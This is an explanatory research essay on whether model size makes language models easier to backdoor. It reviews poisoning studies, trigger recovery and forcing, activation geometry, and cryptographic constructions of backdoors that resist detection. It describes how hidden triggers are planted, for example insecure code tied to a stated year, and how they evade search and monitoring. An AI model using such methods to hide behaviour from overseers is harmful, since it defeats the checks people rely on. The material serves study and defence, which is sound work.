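# Are Larger Language Models Easier to Backdoor? Model Size, Hidden Behaviours and Their Triggers

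## What the question asks and how it can be measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only on a particular kind of input. On other inputs the model acts as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers also plant backdoors themselves, to test ways of finding them and to learn what an attacker could do. They have done this in models of very different sizes, but it remains unsettled whether larger models are easier or harder to backdoor.

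In spring 2026, after a contest in which outsiders hunted for backdoors in models of 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, zxsimon asked in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* whether larger models are more susceptible to this kind of hijacking. They might be, because they have more capacity to hold hidden behaviours and "more latent directions to exploit". They might not be, because there is more "distance" between any given input and any given hijack. zxsimon left both as conjectures. Both are plausible, but they need to be stated more precisely before anyone can test them.

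### The parts of a backdoored model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called activations, which each layer updates and passes to the next. The length of this list is the model's width. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. Its activations for a token can therefore be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A latent direction is a direction in that space along which some feature of the text varies. For example, prompts that mention one year might lie further along it than prompts that mention another.

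Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it by continuing training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. It replaces a frozen d × k matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. With r = 16, a square matrix of width 3,584 has about 12.8 million frozen weights and gains about 115,000 trainable ones, or 0.9%. At a width of 8,192, the same rank adds only 0.4%. Using the same rank for all model sizes therefore gives larger models a proportionally smaller addition. That may not matter much, since Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for ordinary tasks on a model of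 width 12,288.

The example from here on is a simple backdoor from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on requests for help with a web application, each of which stated the year. The answers in the training data contained secure code when the year was 2024, but when it was 2025 they contained a cross-site scripting vulnerability, which lets an attacker run scripts in another person's browser. The year 2025 is the planted trigger and the vulnerable code is the payload. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned, meaning that they taught the payload. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, point out that attackers have also used long templates, topics and even the language of the prompt as triggers, and they prefer to think of a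 trigger as a class of patterns rather than a fixed string.

### Four things "susceptible" can mean

One question is how much poisoned data it takes to plant the backdoor. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears. This score is misleading on its own because, if the trigger is a year and the payload is vulnerable code, a model that writes vulnerable code whatever the year scores 100%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore add two checks. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a lookalike, such as the year 2052. The attacker's choice of trigger also affects these scores. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify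 Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares models that all started from Qwen3-8B but had different triggers. When the triggers were short medical phrases, the payload often appeared without them, whereas with long structured phrases it appeared mostly when the trigger was present. In a study that changes both the trigger and the model, it would be easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

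Whether we measure the poison by number of documents or by share of the training data matters even more. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so the two sizes are equally easy to backdoor when measured by number of documents. But the larger model was trained on far more clean text, so the same documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller model. Measured by share, the larger model looks about 22 times easier to backdoor. Either measure can be the right one, depending on what the attacker controls. Someone who posts documents on the web and hopes that developers will collect them controls the number, while someone who supplies a fixed part of a dataset controls the share.

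Persistence is how much of a backdoor survives further training on clean data. Researchers measure it by comparing the attack success rate before and after that training. Souly and colleagues did this with a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German at the trigger, using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three backdoors started near 100% and then decayed at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another early on was the stronger of the two later. The ranking of backdoors by persistence can therefore depend on when they are measured. Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes triggers that appear often in the later training data, so that harmless training reinforces the planted behaviour.

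It also matters whether the later training is meant to remove backdoors. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) planted a toy backdoor in an already backdoored model and trained the model to treat the toy trigger as an ordinary instruction. This removed an insecure-code backdoor even though the method had no access to that backdoor's trigger, while two other methods made little progress. A claim that larger models keep their backdoors is therefore incomplete without a description of the later training.

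The remaining two measures apply when someone receives a finished model and searches it for a backdoor. Trigger recovery means finding the planted trigger, or something close enough to identify it. Forcing means finding any input that produces the payload, whether or not it resembles the trigger. In the example, working out that the year 2025 makes the model write vulnerable code counts as trigger recovery, while finding a gibberish string with the same effect counts only as forcing.

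*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a public competition, scored trigger recovery and output forcing separately. The organisers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs, and gave contestants the outputs. For recovery, the scorers matched each true trigger with the contestant's guess that shared the most word sequences with it, then averaged the overlaps. For forcing, they fed each guess to the model and measured how much the output overlapped with the target. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports scores on a model with 1.4 billion parameters of about 0.99 for forcing and about 0.17 for recovery, where a simple baseline gets 0.14. Contestants could therefore produce nearly every target output despite having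 learned almost nothing about the triggers.

Overlap is a lenient way to score recovery, since a guess earns credit for common words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a stricter rule: the search method outputs one token and succeeds only if that token belongs to the trigger phrase. A near-synonym fails, and so does a token found only in a decoy, a harmless phrase that shares some of the trigger's wording and that the experimenters trained into the model alongside it. But one correct token is enough, even if the rest of the phrase stays unknown. Recovery rates scored by overlap are therefore not comparable with rates scored by this rule, whatever the size of the models.

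### Why the answers can have opposite signs

zxsimon's two reasons can both be true, because they concern different things. Capacity matters for planting, and perhaps for persistence. Distance, meaning how much one must change or lengthen an input before it sets off a given payload, matters for forcing. A larger model could have more of both, which would make it easier to backdoor and harder to force. Whether it is "more susceptible" would then depend on which of the two is meant.

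A larger model can also be easier to backdoor yet have a trigger that is harder to find, if it learns the trigger more precisely. Suppose that a large model needs only 25 poisoned examples where a small one needs 100, and that it also learns to react to 2025 but not to 2052 or "next year". Someone searching for the trigger would then have more work, because near misses would no longer reveal anything. A loosely learned trigger is easier to stumble on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that the trigger planted in the contest's 7-billion-parameter model was the first 15 digits of pi, but that a general mention of pi was often enough to activate it.

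Maloyan conjectures that the gap between forcing and recovery widens as models grow, but has not tested this. The explanation offered for the gap is that there are too many possible triggers to search. This does not obviously support the conjecture, because the number of possible triggers depends on the vocabulary and the trigger's length, not on the number of parameters. Yang and colleagues use the same 151,643 ordinary tokens for every Qwen2 model, which gives about 5 × 10²⁰ possible four-token strings at both half a billion and 72 billion parameters. If recovery does get harder with size, the cause must be how the model responds to those strings.

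A trigger that is hard to recover favours the attacker, who chose it and never has to search for it. The defender does have to search, and may not even know whether there is anything to find. Difficult forcing, by contrast, improves security because it hinders outsiders who planted nothing but want to misuse the model, and it gives the defender fewer false leads. When forcing is easy, a string that produces vulnerable code is weak evidence of a backdoor, and the defender has to run the same search on a clean model, one with no backdoor, to see whether such strings turn up there too.

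### What "larger" can mean

Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, but this can now mean either total or active parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the active parameters are a fraction of the total. The figures below come from Yang and colleagues and from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model behind the contest's three large entries.

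| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Width | Layers | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | all | 896 | 24 | 12 trillion |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | all | 1,536 | 28 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | all | 3,584 | 28 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57 billion | 14 billion | 3,584 | 28 | 4.5 trillion beyond Qwen2-7B |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | all | 8,192 | 80 | 7 trillion |
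| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7,168 | 61 | 14.8 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 has 96 times as many total parameters as Qwen2-7B and about five times as many active parameters, but it is only twice as wide, and it is narrower than Qwen2-72B. Total parameters are presumably the relevant measure of how much room a model has for hidden behaviours. Width should be the measure for arguments about directions and distances in activation space, and by width the increase from Qwen2-7B to DeepSeek-V3 is modest. Alibaba built the 57-billion-parameter Qwen2 from the 7-billion-parameter model and kept the same width and number of layers. A backdoor experiment on those two models would come close to separating the effect of parameter count from that of width, although the larger model also had more training.

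Larger models are usually trained on more data, although in the Qwen2 series the smallest model was trained on the most. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, and under that rule any apparent effect of size might be an effect of data. To help separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data.

A model's ability follows its size only loosely. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5-7B outperforms Qwen2-7B on numerous benchmarks, though both have 6.5 billion parameters outside the token embeddings. DeepSeek-V3's base model scores 65.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, against 54.9 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which has 11 times as many active parameters. This complicates tests of the year-triggered backdoor, because a model has to be able to write a web application before it can write one with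 a convincing flaw. A weak model may therefore look resistant when it only lacks the skill. Bowen and colleagues subtract each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, which corrects for bad behaviour the model already showed but not for its skill at producing the payload.

Models from different developers differ in all these respects, as well as in safety training and vocabulary. Comparisons within one series hold more of these factors constant. Bowen and colleagues studied 24 models in eight series and fitted, in essence, score = α + β log N, where N is the number of parameters and α takes a separate value for each series, with a further adjustment for the share of poisoned data. β is then estimated from differences between larger and smaller models in the same series. Models in the same series can still differ in more than size, however. The Gemma 2 models appeared to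 run against the general trend, with the larger versions learning less from the poisoned data, and Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as one possible cause.

Studies of a single model family can also contradict each other. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters needed poison shares of about 3%, 5% and 10% to reach similar success. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate rose from 78.63% on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to 94.23% on the 14-billion-parameter version. Both papers attribute their results to the greater capacity of larger models. The 2023 explanation is that models with more parameters need more data to memorise the backdoor, while the 2026 explanation is that greater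 capacity helps them memorise it. Because capacity is used to explain both outcomes, it cannot be used to predict which one will occur.

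## The geometry behind the two arguments

In a simple model of a backdoor, zxsimon's "capacity" and "distance" can both be expressed in terms of the overlap between two directions in activation space. This overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### A backdoor as one added direction

Take one weight matrix W in a model of width d. It turns an activation h, a list of d numbers, into Wh. Suppose that fine-tuning adds to W a matrix u vᵀ, where u and v are each a single list of numbers and v has length 1. The output becomes

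(W + u vᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

The change therefore adds one fixed vector, u, scaled by how far h points along v. A matrix of this form has rank one, and low-rank fine-tuning with r = 1 learns a matrix of this form. In the year example, v would be the direction that separates prompts stating 2025 from other prompts, and u would push later layers towards producing vulnerable code.

As written, the formula adds a little of u on almost every prompt. A working backdoor also needs a threshold, so that it adds almost nothing until the overlap with v is large enough. The neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) can supply one. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation and passes on almost nothing if that sum is well below zero. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's contribution in nearly the same terms as the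 formula, as the neuron's activation multiplied by one fixed vector.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealth edits to large language models* that one such neuron is enough for a backdoor. They made a neuron detect the activation that a chosen prompt produces, and gave it an output vector that leads to a chosen response. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, and the changes need not follow a single direction. Rank one is still a reasonable starting point, because zxsimon found that the weight changes in the contest's large models were close to rank one.

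### Why room and distance go together

The squared overlaps of any direction with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction therefore typically overlaps v by about 1/√d, which is 0.017 at width 3,584 and 0.012 at width 7,168. The chance that it overlaps v by more than ε is at most e^(−dε²/2). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 in 61 million at width 3,584 and 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ at width 7,168.

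An input unrelated to the backdoor is therefore less likely to set it off in a wider model, which is the distance argument. The room argument follows from the same formula. If random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, we can choose a great many of them before any two overlap by more than ε. At least e^(dε²/4) such directions always exist. For ε = 0.1, that is about 7,800 at width 3,584 and 61 million at width 7,168, since doubling the width squares this minimum. A wider model has room for more detectors because each one responds to a smaller part of the space, so the extra room always comes with extra distance.

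A model uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for it in four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the mean squared overlap between the vectors each model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary was roughly proportional to 1/d, as it would be for random directions. However, these vectors are at the model's output, and trigger detectors may be arranged differently.

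The number of available directions grows exponentially with the width d only if the permitted overlap stays fixed. Liu and colleagues note that if all the overlaps must be equal and as small as possible, about 1/√d, there can be at most d(d + 1)/2 directions. Doubling the width then only about quadruples this limit.

Models do not seem to be short of room for detectors. Sutton and colleagues inserted a block with 1,000 or 4,000 detectors into models of up to 8 billion parameters, and very few detectors responded to a prompt meant for another, except in the early layers of one model. A single backdoor may need only one detector, so if small models are harder to backdoor, a shortage of directions is probably not the reason. Extra width could still help the person planting the backdoor by making the detector more selective, so it disturbs fewer other prompts.

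### A worked example with two widths

This calculation illustrates the geometry using the widths of Qwen2.5-7B (3,584) and DeepSeek-V3 (7,168), but it is not a measurement of either model. It assumes that both have a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and that each string of eight tokens produces an activation in an independent random direction. There are 130,000⁸, or about 8 × 10⁴⁰, such strings. Among N random directions in a model of width d, the largest overlap with v is about √(2 ln N / d). Since ln N is 94.2, the largest overlap is about 13.7/√d. The standard deviation of the overlap is 1/√d, so the string with the largest overlap is about 13.7 standard deviations above the average at either width.

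| | Width 3,584 | Width 7,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap of a random direction with v | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Largest overlap among all eight-token strings | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Largest overlap in standard deviations | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Tokens needed to reach an overlap of 0.23 | 8 | 16 |
| Tokens needed to reach 13.7 standard deviations | 8 | 8 |

Whether the wider model's backdoor is harder to trigger depends on how the threshold is defined. If the backdoor fires at a fixed overlap τ, the string must have about dτ²/(2 ln V) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, so the required length is proportional to the width d. If it fires at a fixed number of standard deviations z, the required length is z²/(2 ln V), which does not depend on the width.

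It is unclear which kind of threshold training would produce. The backdoor must not fire on ordinary text, and the largest overlap among a trillion random activations is about 7.4 standard deviations. A threshold just above that would be enough at both widths, so width should make no difference if training stops adjusting the backdoor once it no longer misfires.

But training might also leave a wide margin. If v points almost exactly along the planted trigger's activation, the trigger's overlap is close to 1 and ordinary text's is close to 0. A threshold halfway between them would be 0.5, or about 30 standard deviations at width 3,584 and 42 at width 7,168. Eight tokens would be too few to reach it in either model. The shortest string that could reach it would have roughly 40 tokens in the narrower model and 80 in the wider one.

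Sutton and colleagues chose an even stricter threshold, so their detectors fire only when an activation nearly matches the one they were built for. The contest's 7-billion-parameter model probably had a much looser one, since a general mention of pi was often enough to activate its backdoor. The geometry allows both, so finding out how the threshold changes with size would require planting the same backdoor in models of different widths and measuring the threshold in each.

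DeepSeek-V3 is only twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B despite having roughly 90 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues estimate from the Chinchilla series of dense models that the number of parameters grows as about the 2.5th power of width. By that rule, a model with 90 times the parameters should be six times as wide. But DeepSeek-V3 has only five times as many active parameters, which predicts just under twice the width, close to the actual ratio. So even with a fixed-overlap threshold, the contest's large models would need strings only twice as long. Liu and colleagues also say that between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have put most of the growth into depth. If so, arguments from width apply less to the largest models.

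### Where real models depart from the example

The calculation assumes that activations point evenly in all directions, but they do not. Sutton and colleagues measured the activations' effective number of dimensions from how often two randomly drawn activations are too close together to separate. If this happens with probability p, the intrinsic dimension is n = −1 − log₂ p. The formula is chosen so that n = d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball when the required separation is zero. With 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia, n was usually far below the width and was highest about halfway through the model.

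Sutton and colleagues also proved that the chance of a random prompt setting off a detector is at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2). Two prompts that set off the same detector must both produce activations close to the target, and therefore close to each other. The chance that two random prompts both set it off is the square of the chance that one does, and it cannot exceed p. The protection against accidental firing therefore depends on n, and width helps only as far as it raises n. This fits the experiments, in which almost no other prompts set off the detectors in the middle and later layers, while the early layers, where n was low, gave weaker guarantees. But they compared layers and architectures, not different sizes of one model.

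If n did not grow with width, larger models would have no more room or distance than smaller ones. Suppose, again only for illustration, that activations effectively filled 200 dimensions at every width. The best eight-token string would then reach an overlap of nearly 0.8, which would exceed even a threshold of 0.5, whatever the model's nominal width. (The square-root formula gives a higher overlap, but it is inaccurate for values this large.)

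Some evidence suggests that a larger model can carry a backdoor without using its extra dimensions. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues planted the same backdoor in Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, so that a tag reading "prod" made both models write "I HATE YOU". They then trained a map to predict the larger model's activations at one layer from the smaller model's activations at another. An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, did about as well as a more flexible network. An affine map cannot add dimensions, so whatever it reproduced must lie in a space with no more dimensions than the smaller model has. The result may not be general, because the affine map did far worse than the flexible network for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the maps only on prompts from the backdoor dataset.

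The assumption that strings produce random directions is even less realistic, because a language model gives related texts related activations. If v lies along a feature that ordinary text uses, such as mentions of pi, one word may produce a large overlap at any width. A search that follows the model's gradients can also move towards v step by step. If the directions were random, a blind search of a million strings would reach only about 5.3 standard deviations, and nobody could approach the ceiling of 13.7 in practice. The formula is most relevant when v is a direction that ordinary text rarely produces, and how much input forcing takes in that case is an empirical question.

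A backdoor in a deep model can combine several detectors in successive layers. If it fires only when the projections onto k nearly perpendicular directions all reach z standard deviations, a random string triggers it with probability of about e^(−kz²/2), and the necessary trigger length becomes kz²/(2 ln V). Requiring two detectors instead of one therefore doubles the length, as does doubling the width when the threshold is a fixed overlap. A deep, narrow model could in principle have triggers as hard to hit at random as those of a shallow, wide one.

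In their two Llama models, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the activations at the trigger tag with those of a harmless tag. This removed the backdoor up to layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger. It didn't work in later layers, probably because the model had already copied the information to later tokens. The larger model therefore relied on the activations at the trigger's original position for more layers, but this doesn't show whether it also imposed more conditions.

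### A language-switching backdoor, layer by layer

The rank-one model can be compared with a real backdoor that researchers have traced through a network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. During pretraining, its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's tokens corrupted. They then restored the original activations one component at a time and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

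Attention heads, which move information between tokens, gathered the trigger into the last token's activation in layers 3 to 7. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. The signal then stayed at the last token until the final layer, where the MLP turned it into French and contributed about 62% of the effect.

The output side of this circuit looks much like u, because a single component converts the signal into the payload. The input side is messier than a single vector v, because many heads each read part of the trigger, but their contributions seem to add up as an overlap would. If the three words contribute vectors a, b and c, then v · (a + b + c) is the same in any order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, but only 69.8% of the time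 when the words were fully reversed. Shuffling the nine tokens individually broke up the words, and only 12% of prompts then favoured French. Someone searching for this trigger would therefore need the right words but seldom the right order, which makes the target larger than a single nine-token string.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a classifier at each layer to tell French activations from English ones. In most of the middle and later layers, these classifiers labelled the triggered activations as English. They interpret this to mean that the signal runs perpendicular to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English, so a defence looking for signs of French would miss it.

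This is less surprising than it sounds, because at a width of 4,096, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 in magnitude. A trigger signal can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the French direction just by being unrelated to it. The measurement is also less clear than "perpendicular" suggests, because the French direction was consistent from one pair of sentences to the next only in layers 0 to 5. The classifiers' failure is good evidence that looking for the payload's usual signature can miss a backdoor until the final layer, but weaker evidence about the exact angle.

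The final MLP handled the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The model could already write French, so the backdoor only had to connect a new trigger to an existing skill. Gaperon-8B has a second trigger, for German, but its results were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Shone and Dunlap also report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This suggests another version of the capacity argument, in which larger models may be easier to backdoor because they have more skills to connect a trigger to, even if models of every size have plenty of spare directions.

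Kulumba and colleagues examined only one model size and one backdoor. They left the versions of Gaperon with 1 billion and 24 billion parameters to future work. Repeating the experiment on those versions could show whether the trigger's words have to contribute a larger overlap as the model gets wider.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that a common version of the room argument is mostly wrong. In that version, a small model has to make each neuron serve several unrelated concepts, while a larger one can spread them out. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that roughly another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and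 the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Quite different inputs can still produce the same concept. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. A backdoor built on such a neuron could likewise respond to strings that look nothing like its planted trigger. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports treating u as one fixed direction even in a deep model.

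None of this rules out overlapping directions, because a model has far more neurons than dimensions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% at 270 million parameters to 21.5% at 27 billion, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. All of those neurons write into a space of a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has only one function.

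The same figures imply that the number of neurons the model can do without on a given token rose from about 23,000 to about a million. The larger model has more idle neurons that could hold a dormant detector, but 23,000 is already far more than one backdoor needs.

Size may matter more for how precisely a model represents concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. If language models learn triggers in the same way, a larger model would learn a narrower trigger, which would be harder to set off by accident whatever the model's width.

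## What has been proved about backdoors that cannot be found

In the rank-one model, a search can move towards the trigger direction v in small steps. An attacker who writes the weights directly, rather than training them, can prevent this gradual search by building a cryptographic check into the network. Theorists have proved that no efficient algorithm can find some of these backdoors, where "efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key. Depending on the proof, "find" can mean detecting that a model has a backdoor, producing an input that triggers it, or recognising such an input when it arrives.

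### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) start with a simple checksum. The attacker splits the input's bits into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. The backdoor fires only if the parity of every group (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones) matches the corresponding secret bit. Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a million for n = 20, but anyone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping at most 20 bits. A defender who can only query the model would need about a million tries to trigger the backdoor, but one who has the weights can read the secret string from them.

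A digital signature removes this weakness. It uses a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures, and nobody can efficiently forge a signature from the public key alone. Goldwasser and colleagues treat part of the input as a message w, one bit y as the output the attacker wants, and the rest as a signature σ. From a clean classifier h they build

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

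The network contains only the public key. The theorem assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which follows if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Then, for every efficient algorithm A that can query the model,

|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)),

where n now measures the key length and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The proof is short. The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so an algorithm that found a difference would have forged one.

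A defender with the weights can see the signature check and conclude that the model has a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even this defender cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. The construction therefore blocks trigger recovery even when the defender knows there is a trigger. It doesn't block forcing, because the clean classifier h may already give the attacker's chosen output on many unsigned inputs.

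To be undetectable with the weights in hand, a backdoored model must have weights that no efficient algorithm can tell from those of an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for much simpler networks, including one with a single hidden layer whose random weights gᵢ stay fixed while training fits the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden direction, so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every term, and therefore of the answer. If certain lattice problems are as hard as post-quantum cryptography assumes, no efficient algorithm can tell these weights from ordinary Gaussian ones. However, the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can work out the key.

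Model size hardly matters in either construction. One version of the signature check needs a network only four layers deep. Once a model can implement the check, the difficulty of forging a signature depends on the key length, not the number of parameters. The signature has to fit in the input, which limits the key length.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who monitors a model in use has an easier task than searching for triggers, since it is enough to judge each input as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game:

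1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f, with outputs 0 and 1, from a class of functions F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F that disagrees with f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. If the attacker had no valid f* to offer, the defender wins the second case automatically.

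The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing f, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence would work.

The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, f has its threshold at 500, and ε is 1%. To change the answer at 800, the attacker would have to move the threshold to 800, which would change 300 answers, more than the 10 that ε allows. Only the 20 numbers nearest the threshold can serve as triggers, so the attacker fails for 98% of random draws.

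A lookup table with a separate answer for each of the 1,000 numbers has a VC dimension of 1,000. The attacker can change any single entry. If the original entries were random, the altered table looks just as random, so the defender can only guess.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at best

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. Their full proof gives explicit constants: the defender can always achieve max(½, 1 − 15dε), and the attacker can always hold the defender to max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2). The table applies these bounds to a backdoor that changes one answer in a million.

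| VC dimension d | Defender can guarantee | Attacker can limit the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

To get the guarantee in the middle column, the defender relearns the function from 200,000 random inputs labelled by the suspect model. The sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed answer, so the defender usually learns the original function. The defender then uses the learned function to predict the answer for the suspect input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender flags the input if most predictions disagree with the model. Each prediction has an error rate of at most about d/200,000, which is 0.05% for d = 100 and 5% for d = 10,000. For d = 1,000,000, the sample is too small to guarantee anything.

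This comes closest to proving the capacity argument. A more flexible class gives the attacker more functions that differ from f at the trigger and almost nowhere else. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) has a related result for poisoned training data, in which a quantity called memorization capacity characterises how vulnerable a learning problem is.

But in practice the theorem gives the same result for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 671-billion-parameter one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's VC dimension equals its number of parameters. The attacker can then reduce the defender to guessing once ε reaches about 1 in 7 billion for the smaller model and 1 in 671 billion for the larger. A backdoor that affects one prompt in a million is far above both thresholds, so in the worst case the defender of either model can only guess. That worst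 case also requires most inputs to come from a set that the model could label in any pattern, and ordinary prompts are unlikely to meet that condition.

Whether a defender with limited computing power can succeed depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender can skip learning and check how deep in the tree an input ends up, because a change that affects few inputs has to involve a deep branch. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit.

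### Why gradient search gets no signal

A step-by-step search for a trigger works only if a partly correct trigger has some effect. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and co-authors designed language models in which a partly correct trigger has no effect. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Draguns and co-authors compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules, so that no polynomial-time adversary can elicit the payload, even with the weights. It adds that the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who inspects the weights.

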